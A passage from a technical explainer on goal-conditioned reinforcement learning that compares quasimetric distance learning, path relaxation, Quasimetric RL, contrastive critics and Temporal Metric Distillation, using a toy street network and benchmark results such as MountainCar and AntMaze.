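This condition is narrow. Ignoring discounting, a driver with c = 5 must be between five and ten steps late on every trip, whether the trip is one street long or fifty. The policy that waits at s fails the condition because it is 0, 0 and 9 steps late. The condition is sufficient for the triangle inequality but not necessary. A driver who takes exactly twice the optimal time on every trip has distances that obey the inequality, but fails the condition if the longest trip is more than twice the shortest. Any policy that meets the condition is slower than optimal on every trip, so its distances all obey the inequality even though none of them is optimal.

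A quasimetric network cannot represent the values of a policy like the one that waits at s. This is one way the inequality could hinder training, as Kang and colleagues argue it can.

### Path relaxation on the two trips

When recorded distances violate the inequality, there is a standard way to repair them. Path relaxation, a step in Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, replaces each distance by the cheapest two-leg route:

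d(s, g) ← min over w of [d(s, w) + d(w, g)].

Relaxation never increases a distance, because the waypoint w may be s or g itself. It leaves a distance function unchanged exactly when that function obeys the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues prove in the Temporal Metric Distillation paper that repeated relaxation always converges to a quasimetric.

The two recorded trips were A → B → D → E → C → G and F → B → C → G. For every pair of states, take the average number of steps over the trips that visited the first state and later the second. One round of relaxation is enough:

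| Journey | Average recorded steps | After relaxation | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A to G | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B to C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B to G | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| F to E | no record | 3 | 3 |
| F to G | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Relaxation does some stitching, since it finds the journey from F to E that nobody made. It also lowers the distance from A to G from 5 to 4, by going to B in 1 step and then using the average of 3 from B. It does not get to 3. If a share p of the recorded drivers turned from B towards D, the relaxed distance is

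1 + 4p + 2(1 − p) = 3 + 2p.

The result is 4 with equal numbers of the two trips, and 4.8 with nine copies of trip one for each copy of trip two. It would be 3 only if p were 0, which is impossible here because trip one turned towards D.

After relaxation, the answer no longer depends on which trip a pair of states came from. The 5 was the time of the only driver who started at A, and the 4 accounts for what the other driver did at B. But the answer still depends on how often the drivers took each action at B.

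Even the first kind of dependence disappears only where it made a distance too long. The distance from F to G is also a single driver's time, and it stays at 3 steps although the pooled policy needs 4. No memoryless policy has the travel times in the relaxed column. Every trip from F goes to B first, so under such a policy it should take one step more than the trip from B.

The result also depends on how the averages treat trips that miss a state. Suppose the street from B to C has a junction J halfway along, and the recordings include it. Only trip two passes J. If we average only over trips that visited both states, as *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) does, B to J takes half a step and J to G takes one and a half, so relaxation gives the route A → B → J → G at 3 steps. This is correct here because a driver at B can choose the street. If chance decided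 which way a car left B, the same calculation would still give 3 steps, even though the agent could do no better than 4.

Counting the missed trips prevents this, but it makes the expected time from B to J infinite, because half the trips from B never reach J. Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, objects to step counts as an objective because they implicitly assume that the agent always reaches the goal. Discounted values avoid both problems.

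Relaxing the recorded averages lowers the long distance and leaves the short legs unchanged, but a quasimetric network trained on those averages to minimise squared error spreads the correction over all of them. For A, B and G alone, the averages are 1 from A to B, 3 from B to G and 5 from A to G. The closest distances that satisfy the triangle inequality are 1⅓, 3⅓ and 4⅔. The long distance falls by only a third of a step, and the two short ones each rise by the same amount.

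Relaxation works much better when the short distances are already right. For the policy that waits at s, it lowers the distance from s to g from 11 to the optimal 2. In the horizon paper, Myers and colleagues prove a related result for policies that minimise the optimal successor distance in deterministic environments. If such a policy is optimal throughout the environment for pairs of states closer than some threshold, it is optimal for all pairs. The proof repeatedly doubles the threshold, using waypoints to split each journey into two shorter ones.

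In the street network, the distance from B to C is wrong because it is an average, 2, even though trip two covered it in one step. With that distance corrected to 1, relaxation gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 from A to G. For a neural network, though, correct one-step distances and the triangle inequality only guarantee that the distance from A to G is at most 3. For example, lowering every optimal distance above 2 to 2 gives a quasimetric that still has every one-step distance correct but puts G two steps from A.

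## The view that spreading states apart recovers the shortest path

The optimal distance is one of many quasimetrics that agree with every one-step cost. Wang and colleagues choose the largest of these. Their method, Quasimetric RL, pushes all states as far apart as it can while keeping the distance across each recorded step at or below the cost of that step.

The Quasimetric RL paper explains the rule with a physical analogy. If several chains of different lengths connect two objects and someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first and stops them. The gap between the objects is the length of that chain. In Quasimetric RL, the links are recorded steps, the chains are routes, and training pulls all pairs of states apart at once.

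### The objective and its proof

For a quasimetric d, the objective is

maximise E[d(s, g)] over randomly sampled states s and goals g,

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ c(s, s′) for every recorded transition from s to s′,

where c(s, s′) is the cost of the transition, usually one step. Assume for now that actions have no random outcomes and that the recordings contain every transition the environment allows. The proof that the solution is the optimal distance d* has two halves.

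The first half shows that d can't be too long. Take any route from s to g, with stops s₁, s₂ and so on. Applying the triangle inequality at each stop gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(s_n, g).

Each term on the right is at most the cost of its step, so d(s, g) is at most the cost of the whole route. This holds for every route, including the shortest, so d(s, g) ≤ d*(s, g).

The second half of the argument shows that d can't be too short. The optimal distance d* is itself a quasimetric, and it meets the constraints because the shortest path from s to s′ is never longer than the direct step. Since d has the highest average of all quasimetrics that meet the constraints, its average is at least as high as that of d*. But d never exceeds d* for any pair, so it must equal d* on every pair, except perhaps pairs that the sampling never draws.

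A single function reaches the upper limit for all pairs at once, so lengthening one distance never requires shortening another. It also doesn't matter how often each pair appears in the average, as long as every pair appears.

In this argument, the behaviour policy matters only because it determines which transitions are in the data. Monte Carlo estimation and SARSA average over the actions that policy took, whereas quasimetric RL applies the same constraint to a transition however often it appears. Quasimetric RL also doesn't use the learned targets of TD learning, so it avoids the over-optimism they can spread.

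The first half of the proof is useful even when training stops early. Search algorithms such as A* use an estimate of the remaining distance, and they always find a shortest route if that estimate is never too high. As Wang and colleagues point out, a quasimetric that respects the one-step costs never overestimates this distance.

### Solving it for the two trips

The recordings in the street network were A → B → D → E → C → G and F → B → C → G. They contain seven different transitions, and each gives one constraint:

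d(A, B), d(B, D), d(D, E), d(E, C), d(C, G), d(F, B) and d(B, C) are all at most 1.

The route through D and E limits the distance from A to G to 5, and the route from B straight to C limits it to 3. The largest distance allowed is therefore 3, which is the optimal distance. The behaviour distances of 4 and 5 both break a constraint. Capping every distance at 2 breaks none, but it scores lower, with an average of 1.65 steps over the 20 pairs of states that have a route between them, compared with 1.9 for the optimal distances.

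With nine copies of trip one for each copy of trip two, the requirement that d(A, B) is at most 1 appears nine times as often. The answer is still 3, whereas the pooled behaviour distance rose to 4.8. Removing trip two would change the answer to 5, because the data would no longer contain B → C.

The example also shows that the objective, as simply stated, can grow without limit. The recordings contain no route from G back to A, so no constraint limits that distance, and the average over all pairs can grow with it. The proof needs finite optimal distances. In practice, a later adjustment to the objective prevents this unlimited growth.

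### The linear program behind it

Operations researchers have long computed optimal costs by linear programming, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 1960 and 1970. Fix a goal g and let J(s) be the estimated cost of reaching it from s, with J(g) = 0. Without random outcomes, the program is

maximise Σ w(s) J(s), subject to J(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + J(s′) for every possible transition,

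where the weights w(s) are positive. MIT's *Lecture Note 16* (2004) gives the standard argument for discounted costs. Any J that meets the constraints is at most the optimal cost in every state, so the optimal cost is the only solution, whatever the weights.

For a quasimetric, the constraints of Quasimetric RL imply the constraints of this program for every goal:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, s′) + d(s′, g) ≤ c(s, s′) + d(s′, g).

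The reverse also holds, since setting g = s′ reduces the program's constraint to d(s, s′) ≤ c(s, s′). Quasimetric RL therefore solves the linear programs for all goals together, searching only among quasimetrics. This restriction doesn't change the solution, which is a quasimetric anyway.

Quasimetric learning needs far fewer constraints than the linear program, which by Wang and colleagues' count has one for every combination of action, state and goal. In their MountainCar test, with 25,600 states and three actions, the linear program would have almost 2 billion constraints. Quasimetric learning needs at most 76,800 one-step constraints, because the network's structure enforces the rest.

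The linear program also handles random outcomes by averaging J over the possible next states. Quasimetric RL constrains each recorded transition separately, so the two agree only when the environment is deterministic.

Research on linear programming also suggests that the data might regain some influence when a limited formula has to produce all the values. The weights then matter, because improving the estimate in one state may worsen it in another. MIT's note proves that maximising the weighted sum is then the same as minimising the weighted error, so states with more weight get better estimates. Li, Cire and colleagues (2026) tested this on queueing and scheduling problems in *Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming*. They found that matching the weights to the states that the resulting policy visits could improve that policy considerably, but helped less when the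 formula was too simple to use them.

Quasimetric RL weights each pair of state and goal by how often it is sampled. Wang and colleagues usually draw the start from the beginning of a random recorded transition and the goal from the end of another. A network too small to represent d* exactly would therefore tend to be most accurate for pairs of states that the behaviour policy visited often. The result would depend on the policy much less than if the network learned the policy's travel times, but the proof rules out this dependence only for a network that can represent every quasimetric.

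### What the recovery theorems assume

Wang and colleagues state the result as two theorems, both for deterministic environments. The first covers the ideal case, in which the optimisation runs over all quasimetrics. The solution then equals d* for almost every sampled state and goal, provided that the sampled pairs cover the pairs of interest and the constraints cover the available transitions.

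Their second theorem covers networks that are only approximately right. It assumes a compact state space, a continuous optimal distance and a family of networks that can approximate any quasimetric to within a small error everywhere. Each one-step distance may now exceed its cost by up to ε. If every step costs 1, then for any tolerance δ the learned distance satisfies

(1 + ε) d*(s, g) − δ ≤ d(s, g) ≤ (1 + ε) d*(s, g)

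for all but a share of at most ε · E[d*] / δ of the sampled pairs.

The upper limit follows as before, except that each step now counts for at most 1 + ε. For the lower limit, Wang and colleagues imagine an environment in which every step is ε/2 longer, and they approximate its optimal distance to within ε/2. The resulting network meets the relaxed constraints and is nowhere below d*. The network that maximizes the average distance under those constraints must therefore average at least E[d*]. Suppose it falls more than δ short of (1 + ε) d* on a share p of the pairs. Its average is then at most (1 + ε) E[d*] − pδ, and combining the two bounds gives p ≤ ε · E[d*] / δ.

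For example, suppose the average distance is 50 steps and ε is 0.001. Then at most 5% of pairs can fall more than one step short of 1.001 times the optimal distance. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With ε = 0.25 and the same one-step tolerance, the upper limit is 1,250% of pairs, so the guarantee no longer restricts how many pairs can fall short.

The continuity assumption rules out continuous spaces where every step adds 1 to the distance, because the optimal distance then jumps from 0 at the goal to at least 1 everywhere else. This problem doesn't arise on a finite grid of states, like the one in the MountainCar test, so the theorem applies there provided every state can reach every other. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network in the family, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

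### Turning the objective into a training loss

Gradient descent can't easily enforce a separate constraint for each of thousands of transitions. Wang and colleagues replace them with one constraint on the average squared excess and attach a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that adjusts itself during training:

minimise over the network, and maximise over λ ≥ 0:

−E[φ(d(s, g))] + λ (E[max(d(s, s′) − c(s, s′), 0)²] − ε²).

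The first term pushes states apart using an increasing function φ. The second penalises steps that have become too long. Its weight, λ, grows when the average squared excess is above ε² and shrinks when it is below, which lets the states spread further. Wang and colleagues start λ at 0.01 and use ε = 0.25 in all their experiments, with an Interval Quasimetric Embedding as the network.

This version departs from the theorems in a way that matters for whose distances the agent learns. The theorems limit every transition, but the loss limits an average over recorded transitions, so a rare transition can exceed its cost by more than a common one. In the street network, take φ(d) = d, ignore pairs with no route between them and give the other 20 equal weight. The best solution with ε = 0.25 then depends on the mix of trips:

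| Recordings | B to C | A to G |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each trip | 1.31 | 3.71 |
| Nine copies of trip one, one of trip two | 2.18 | 4.41 |
| Every transition held to its cost | 1 | 3 |

The frequency of the trips affects the answer again, because only trip two contains B → C and the solution stretches the rare step most. The excess shrinks in proportion to ε, so a smaller ε brings the answer closer to 3. But in a large dataset, the excess on a rare transition can be larger. If a transition occurs once in 200,000 and all the others stay within their costs, its learned distance can be more than 100 steps too long without violating the constraint on the average. A neural network may not make such a large error, because it gives similar distances to similar transitions. Still, the claim that the mix of trips makes no difference is exactly true only for the original objective.

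The function φ deals with a separate problem. Wang and colleagues found that maximising the plain average makes the weights in the later layers of the network grow, so that λ constantly has to catch up. They therefore use a function that flattens out at large distances:

φ(x) = −100 · log(1 + exp(5 − x/100)).

The slope of φ is about 0.99 at a distance of 0, 0.5 at 500 steps and less than 0.01 at 1,000, so nearby pairs get almost full weight and very distant pairs get almost none. Wang and colleagues compare this weighting to discounting in Q-learning. They describe φ as convex, but it is concave because its slope falls as distance grows.

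With exact constraints, φ doesn't change the answer, because d* is the largest permitted distance for every pair and so also maximizes any increasing function of distance. Since φ never rises above zero, a pair with no route between its states can no longer make the objective infinite. The distance for such a pair grows until increasing it further barely raises the objective.

Later methods spread states apart in the same way but change the local constraint. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) and *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) limit how fast the distance can change around a state, so the constraint no longer applies only along recorded steps.

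### From distances to actions

An agent can't choose an action from the distances between states alone. To compare actions, it needs the cost of taking action a in state s and then travelling optimally to the goal g. This is c(s, s′) + d*(s′, g), where s′ is the next state. Apart from the sign, it is the action value, or Q-value, that Q-learning estimates. The agent must compute it before acting, so it has to predict s′.

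Wang and colleagues add a network T that makes this prediction on encoded states. It takes the vector f(s) and the action a and returns a vector ẑ, which should match the encoding z′ = f(s′) of the actual next state. The training loss measures the mismatch with the learned distance itself, in both directions:

½ [d(ẑ, z′)² + d(z′, ẑ)²].

An ordinary squared difference between the vectors would have no meaningful scale, and Wang and colleagues found that it worked less well. With the learned distance, the mismatch is in units of cost, and the triangle inequality turns it into a guarantee. If both distances are at most δ, then for any goal g

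d(ẑ, f(g)) ≤ d(ẑ, z′) + d(z′, f(g)) ≤ δ + d(z′, f(g)),

and the same argument with ẑ and z′ exchanged gives the opposite limit. The prediction therefore changes the estimated distance to any goal by at most δ, even a goal hundreds of steps away, although training only ever compared neighbouring states.

At B in the street network, turning towards C takes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 steps in total and turning towards D takes 1 + 3 = 4, so a prediction error of 0.1 can't reverse the choice. The guarantee covers only actions for which T is accurate. Wang and colleagues leave extending their recovery theorems to action values for future work.

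When there are only a few actions, the agent can try each one in T and take the best. For continuous actions, Wang and colleagues train a policy network to choose the action that minimises the predicted distance. In their offline maze experiments, they also give this network a small reward for imitating the recorded actions. The agent's actions can therefore depend on the policy that collected the data even when its distances do not.

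### The MountainCar test

In MountainCar, the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to roll back and forth to gain speed. The state is the car's position and velocity. Wang and colleagues divided each into 160 bins, which gives 25,600 states, and rounded the state to the nearest bin after every step. With so few states, they could compute the true optimal distances and compare them with the learned ones.

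The data came from a driver that chose among the three actions uniformly at random. It made 1,019 trips, totaling 199,888 transitions, and each trip ended at the top of the hill or after 250 steps. As in the corridor, random driving is a demanding test because the driver's travel times are far from optimal.

The top of the hill is a set of states, so Wang and colleagues added one extra state to represent the whole set, along with 240 transitions leading into it. They then tested the agents on this goal and on nine others spread over the state space. An agent succeeded at one of the nine if it reached any state in a 13 by 13 block around the goal. Each agent started once from each of the 25,600 states and had 200 steps to arrive. The scores below are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation across runs, and 100 again means full knowledge of the dynamics. All the methods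 in the table learned to reach many goals.

| Learning rule | Network | Top of the hill | Nine goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | Quasimetric | 95.9 ± 0.6 | 85.6 ± 3.6 |
| Contrastive | Unconstrained | 83.9 ± 8.0 | 53.8 ± 32.9 |
| Contrastive | Quasimetric | 83.9 ± 8.7 | 72.3 ± 4.6 |
| Q-learning, relabelled | Unconstrained | 89.3 ± 11.7 | 22.1 ± 8.7 |
| Q-learning, relabelled | Quasimetric | 96.3 ± 0.4 | 85.5 ± 3.7 |

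Relabelling means treating a state the car happened to reach as if it had been the goal, so Q-learning can train on many goals from the same trips.

Changing only the network to a quasimetric one adds about 63 points for Q-learning and 19 for contrastive learning on the nine goals, although the second figure is very uncertain because the unconstrained contrastive method's scores vary so much between runs. On the hilltop, the same change adds seven points for Q-learning and nothing for contrastive learning. Ordinary Q-learning scores 98.7 when it has to learn only the hilltop, so it struggles with handling many goals.

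When only the learning rule changes and the type of quasimetric network stays the same, Q-learning matches Quasimetric RL on both tests, and contrastive learning is 13 points behind on the nine goals. Contrastive learning estimates the random driver's distances, while the other two rules aim at optimal ones, so its lower score fits the view that the triangle inequality alone is not enough. The results support aiming at the optimal distance, but they don't show that spreading states apart leads to better driving than Q-learning does.

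The most direct evidence that spreading states apart recovers optimal distances comes from Wang and colleagues, who plotted the learned distance for every state next to the true one. Quasimetric RL reproduced the sharp boundaries between states that need different manoeuvres, while Q-learning with a quasimetric network blurred them. Quasimetric RL's plots also took on the right shape much earlier in training. However, the comparison is only visual, with no measured error.

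Some of the differences may also come from the training set-up. The Q-learning agent with the quasimetric network used a discount factor of 0.95. With a reward of −1 per step, its discounted return can never fall below −20, and the returns for goals 100 and 110 steps away differ by only about 0.05, which alone could blur the plots. The contrastive methods trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 1,024, while Quasimetric RL trained for 500,000 updates on batches of 4,096, or 20 times as many samples. The contrastive methods also acted through a trained policy network, while the other agents compared the three actions directly. The 13-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of the objective alone.

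The table has no row for the spreading objective with an unconstrained network because, without the triangle inequality, the one-step constraints would limit only the distances between neighbouring states, and training could push every other distance up indefinitely. That would explain why training failed when Kang and colleagues gave Quasimetric RL an ordinary network. Quasimetric RL's architecture and objective therefore can't be credited separately. A symmetric distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the symmetric version could still train.

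### maze2d and Fetch

Wang and colleagues also ran larger tests in 2023, on benchmarks that OGBench has since replaced for offline goal-reaching. In maze2d, an agent learns from recorded trips to move a ball through three mazes. A score of 100 matches the performance of a hand-written controller. The comparison included MSG, which combines 64 separately trained value networks to avoid overconfident estimates.

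| Method | Original goal, average of three mazes | Random goals, average of three mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | 142.3 | 162.9 |
| Contrastive learning | 62.3 | 150.7 |
| MSG | 105.8 | not tested |
| MSG, relabelled | 63.6 | 57.4 |

On average, contrastive learning came close to Quasimetric RL on random goals but fell far behind it on the benchmark's original goal. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the recorded agent was not trying to reach that goal, which would make its travel times there a poor guide. In the smallest maze, however, Quasimetric RL did worse on the original goal, scoring 71.7 against 95.1 for contrastive learning and 101.1 for MSG.

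The learned distances also helped a planner that simulates many random sequences of actions a few steps ahead. The planner averaged 16.2 on the original goal when it used the exact dynamics of the maze without learned distances. It averaged 50.7 with the dynamics and distances learned by Quasimetric RL, even though the learned dynamics were only approximate.

In the Fetch tasks, a simulated robot arm must reach a point, push a block or slide a puck. Here the agents gathered their own experience, so the behaviour policy improved as they learned. Quasimetric RL matched the final performance of contrastive learning with 4.9 times less experience on pushing and 2.7 times less on sliding. It also learned reaching and pushing from camera images. No method made real progress on sliding from images, and Wang and colleagues left that task out.

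These tasks separate Quasimetric RL from Q-learning more clearly than MountainCar did. The arm has continuous actions, so the Q-learning agents used DDPG, a variant that trains a policy network alongside the values. With quasimetric networks, DDPG was among the weakest methods, likely because of a limitation described on Wang, Torralba and colleagues' project page, *Overview of Quasimetric RL (QRL)* (2023). The usual convergence proofs for such algorithms require a network that can represent every intermediate estimate, including the values of policies that are still poor, and a quasimetric network can't always do that. Quasimetric RL doesn't evaluate intermediate policies, because its constraints refer only to the costs of single steps.

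## The view that optimality needs further constraints beyond the triangle inequality

Quasimetric RL uses the recordings as single steps and ignores how long the recorded trips took. Other methods start from whole trips, first learning the behaviour distance by contrastive learning and then adding conditions that the optimal distance satisfies but the behaviour distance does not. They aim to keep the strengths of Monte Carlo estimation on distant goals while removing the habits of the policy that collected the data.

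### What a contrastive critic estimates

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a network known as a critic, which takes a state s, an action a and a candidate future state g and returns a score f(s, a, g). The score has to tell true futures from random states, and the true futures lie a random number of steps ahead, more often few than many. The best possible critic has a known form:

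f(s, a, g) = log [p^β(g | s, a) / p(g)].

Here p^β(g | s, a) is the discounted chance of being at g after taking action a in state s and then following the behaviour policy β, and p(g) is how often g occurs as a future state overall. The numerator is the behaviour policy's action value for reaching g. Since p(g) doesn't depend on the action, the highest-scoring action is the one that makes g most likely.

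This formula does not optimize the actions that follow the first one. If the recorded agent had different goals on different trips, the critic pools the trips, so it estimates how often the agent ended up at g regardless of its goal. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore call the method on-policy, meaning that it evaluates only the policy that collected the data. *Contrastive Value Learning* (2022) also warns that the values it estimates are generally not optimal. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) still equates the critic with the policy's discounted chance of being at the goal.

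An agent that takes the highest-scoring action can still do better than the policy that collected the data. At B in the street network, the critic's estimated distance to G is two steps via C and four via D, so the agent turns towards C. But this improvement doesn't affect earlier decisions. The only recorded trip from A took five steps, so at A the agent still chooses the four-step toll road. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that contrastive learning on a fixed dataset gives approximately one step of policy improvement. An agent that can gather new data can repeat the process, but an offline agent can't.

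Their proof also requires a filter that discards examples whose path would have been much more or much less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. The filter could hurt performance in practice, so they left it out of their main experiments.

### From scores to the successor distance

A contrastive score needs further adjustment before it can serve as a distance. Myers and colleagues' 2024 paper on temporal distances gives an example with three states in a row, 1 → 2 → 3, where the agent stays at 3 once it arrives. With γ = 0.9 and a start at 1, the discounted probability of being at state 2 is 0.09 and that of being at state 3 is 0.81. By these probabilities alone, state 3 would seem closer than state 2, even though the agent can only reach it through state 2. The probability is higher for state 3 because the agent spends only one step at state 2 before moving to state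 3 and staying there.

The remedy is to compare each start with a start at the goal itself. Leaving out the actions for now, subtract the score from s to g from the score of g with itself:

d(s, g) = f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)].

The overall frequency p(g) cancels, and the result is the successor distance. In the example, the chance of being at state 2 when starting there is 0.1, and 0.1 / 0.09 = 1 / 0.9, which is one step. For state 3 the ratio is 1 / 0.81, which is two steps. (Dividing the log by log(1/γ) converts it to steps.)

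The subtraction works because an agent can't be at g before it first arrives, and after arriving it behaves like an agent that started there. If T is the number of steps until the first arrival, then

p(g | s) = E[γ^T] · p(g | g).

The ratio therefore removes everything that happens after arrival and leaves E[γ^T], the value of reaching the goal.

The distance also stays finite when the agent might never reach a state. In a second example from the same paper, the agent moves from state 1 to either 2 or 3 with equal probability, then to 4. State 4 is two steps from state 1. The distance from 1 to 2 is one step plus log 2 for the risk of missing it, or about 7.6 steps in total at γ = 0.9.

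Each policy has its own successor distance. The optimal version takes the smallest for every pair of states:

d^π(s, g) = log [p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s)] and d*(s, g) = min over π of d^π(s, g).

The best policy for one goal is rarely the best for another, so usually no single policy's distances match d* for every goal. On the two recorded trips, with γ = 0.9, the pooled policy's successor distance from A to G is 3.95 steps, while the optimal distance is 3. Both distance functions are quasimetrics, so the triangle inequality can't rule out either one, and the recordings contain only futures under the behaviour policy.

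### Contrastive Metric Distillation

Myers and colleagues turn the successor distance into a learning method called Contrastive Metric Distillation, which has two versions. The one-step version builds the subtraction into the critic:

f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d((s, a), g),

where d is a quasimetric network and c is an ordinary network that absorbs whatever depends on the goal alone. After training, the agent keeps d and discards c. The two-step version trains an ordinary critic first, performs the subtraction, and then fits a quasimetric network to the result. For a state and goal from the same trajectory, a constraint keeps the distance from rising above the critic's estimate. For other pairs, the loss pushes the distance up if it is below the estimate.

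The paper defines the successor distance with a minimum over policies, but the solution in its lemma about the one-step version contains only the data policy's probabilities. The learning target of Contrastive Metric Distillation is therefore the behaviour distance. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, later state that contrastive learning can recover the behaviour distance but not the optimal one.

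The quasimetric network compares two state-action pairs, so the goal needs an action too. If several policies collected the data, the action at the goal indicates which policy produced the trajectory, and so where the trajectory probably began. Myers and colleagues remove this information by shuffling the goal actions between training examples. They call the resulting property "action-invariance", but this differs from the action invariance that their next method relies on.

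To test stitching, they built a two-dimensional navigation task with four types of trajectory, each running in one direction. Some journeys between states required pieces of more than one type. They drew paths by repeatedly moving to the nearby state with the smallest learned distance to the goal. These paths joined pieces of different trajectories correctly and followed the direction of the recorded travel. They then trained policies and measured how often each reached randomly chosen goals. Contrastive Metric Distillation reached about 80% of them. The best of the earlier methods, which included Quasimetric RL, Q-learning, imitation, and contrastive learning without a quasimetric network, reached about 50%.

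The last of these is the most informative comparison, because it used the same contrastive features. Adding the quasimetric structure clearly helped the agent join trajectories. But a high success rate doesn't mean the distances were optimal, since an agent that reaches the goal by a detour also succeeds.

The advantage also appeared in AntMaze, an older benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. These are the success rates, in percent, on the two datasets for the largest maze:

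| Method | Large, play | Large, diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Metric Distillation, one-step | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Contrastive Metric Distillation, two-step | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| Contrastive learning | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| Quasimetric RL | 52.9 | 51.5 |

Myers and colleagues restricted this comparison to small networks of similar size. In it, a method that targets the behaviour distance beat one that targets the optimal distance, so other sources of error must have mattered more than the choice of target.

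### Action invariance and the one-step average

Temporal Metric Distillation, which Myers and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds two conditions to the triangle inequality, both involving distances to and from state-action pairs. The pair (s, a) represents the moment after the agent in state s has committed to action a but before the environment responds.

The first condition is action invariance:

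d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every state s and every action a.

The optimal distance satisfies action invariance because an agent is free to commit to any action immediately. The behaviour distance usually doesn't. If the behaviour policy takes action a with probability β(a | s) and never returns to s, its distance from s to (s, a) is −log β(a | s). At B, where the pooled driver turns towards C half the time, this is log 2, or 6.58 steps at γ = 0.9, although turning towards C takes no time. With nine copies of trip one for each copy of trip two, the distance rises to 21.85 steps. The behaviour distance thus adds more steps the less likely the policy is to take an action, and action invariance removes them.

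The second condition connects each state-action pair to the states that can follow it:

d((s, a), g) = −log E[exp(−d(s′, g))] − log γ,

where the average is over the possible next states s′. In terms of values, with V = exp(−d) for states and Q = exp(−d) for state-action pairs, the condition is Q(s, a, g) = γ E[V(s′, g)]. If the action has only one possible outcome, it says that the distance from (s, a) is one step more than the distance from s′.

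This rule averages over what the environment does and doesn't compare actions. A fixed policy's distance also satisfies it, so the second condition can't identify the optimal distance without action invariance.

### How free choices replace the maximum

Temporal Metric Distillation never computes the maximum over actions that makes Q-learning prone to over-optimism. To see what replaces it, apply the triangle inequality to a journey from s to g with (s, a) as the waypoint:

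d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g).

Action invariance makes the first term on the right zero, so

d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g).

This holds for every action, including the best one. The distance from s can therefore be no greater than the distance from s after its best action:

d(s, g) ≤ min over a of d((s, a), g), or equivalently V(s, g) ≥ max over a of Q(s, a, g).

In the street network, the agent has two actions at B. The one-step condition puts G two steps away after turning towards C and four steps away after turning towards D. The distance from B to G can then be at most 2. The single action at A leads to B, so the distance from A to G is at most 1 + 2 = 3. The table compares these answers with the pooled policy's successor distances at γ = 0.9:

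| Distance, in steps | Pooled policy, one copy of each trip | Pooled policy, nine copies of trip one | With action invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B to (B, towards C) | 6.58 | 21.85 | 0 |
| From B to (B, towards D) | 6.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| From (B, towards C) to G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| From (B, towards D) to G | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| From B to G | 2.95 | 3.78 | 2 |
| From A to G | 3.95 | 4.78 | 3 |

The pooled policy's distances already satisfy the triangle inequality. The route from B to G through (B, towards C) has length 6.58 + 2 = 8.58, so the inequality doesn't lower the distance of 2.95 from B to G. Once the choice to head towards C adds no distance, the same inequality lowers the distance from B to G to 2. The mix of trips then no longer matters, because the choice adds no distance however rarely the drivers made it.

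The argument so far gives only upper limits on the distances. The triangle inequality and action invariance therefore supply only half of Bellman optimality, the condition that Q-learning enforces, although the project page for *Offline Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Distance Representations*, by Myers, Zheng and colleagues, says that they "correspond to Bellman optimality". For example, if every state is at distance 0 from every other state, and every state-action pair is one step from every state, the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, action invariance and the one-step condition but are useless for finding a route. Something else has to stop the distances from becoming too short, and in Temporal Metric Distillation that is the contrastive starting point.

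### The convergence theorem

Myers and colleagues write each condition as an operator, meaning a rule that turns one distance function into another:

- 𝓘 sets the distance from each state s to each of its pairs (s, a) to zero.
- 𝓣 replaces the distance from each pair (s, a) to a goal by the one-step average.
- 𝓟* applies path relaxation repeatedly until nothing changes.

Their theorem starts from the behaviour policy's successor distance d^β and applies the three operators in that order, again and again. In the limit, the result is the optimal successor distance:

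(𝓟* ∘ 𝓣 ∘ 𝓘)^n d^β → d* as n → ∞.

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on each update shrinking the error by a fixed factor. That property fails here, so the proof needs a different argument. The starting distance is never below d*, because d* is the minimum over all policies and β is one of them. Updates never increase the distances between states or take them below d*. The distances therefore converge, and it remains to show that their limit is d*.

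Suppose the three operators no longer change the distance. The one-step average and the limits derived above then give

Q(s, a, g) ≥ γ E[V(s′, g)] ≥ γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)].

The expression on the right is the Q-learning update. Applying it repeatedly leads to the optimal value, so Q is at least that value. The distances never fell below d*, so Q is also at most the optimal value, and the two must be equal. The upper bound fails for the useless all-zero solution, which lies below d*.

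The theorem holds even with poor data and a stochastic environment. It requires a behaviour policy with full coverage, meaning that every action has some chance of being taken in every state. That chance can be tiny, since nine copies of trip one lead to the same limit as one copy, but it can't be zero. If nobody ever turned from B towards C, the recordings would give no starting value for the distance from (B, towards C) to G. Datasets of expert robot movements fall far short of full coverage because the expert takes only a narrow range of actions in each position. The theorem also assumes that contrastive learning has estimated the starting distance exactly.

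### From three operators to one loss

A neural network can't apply the operators one after another to every pair of states. Temporal Metric Distillation uses a Metric Residual Network, which satisfies the triangle inequality by construction, so it needs no separate loss for 𝓟*. It uses three loss terms for the remaining constraints.

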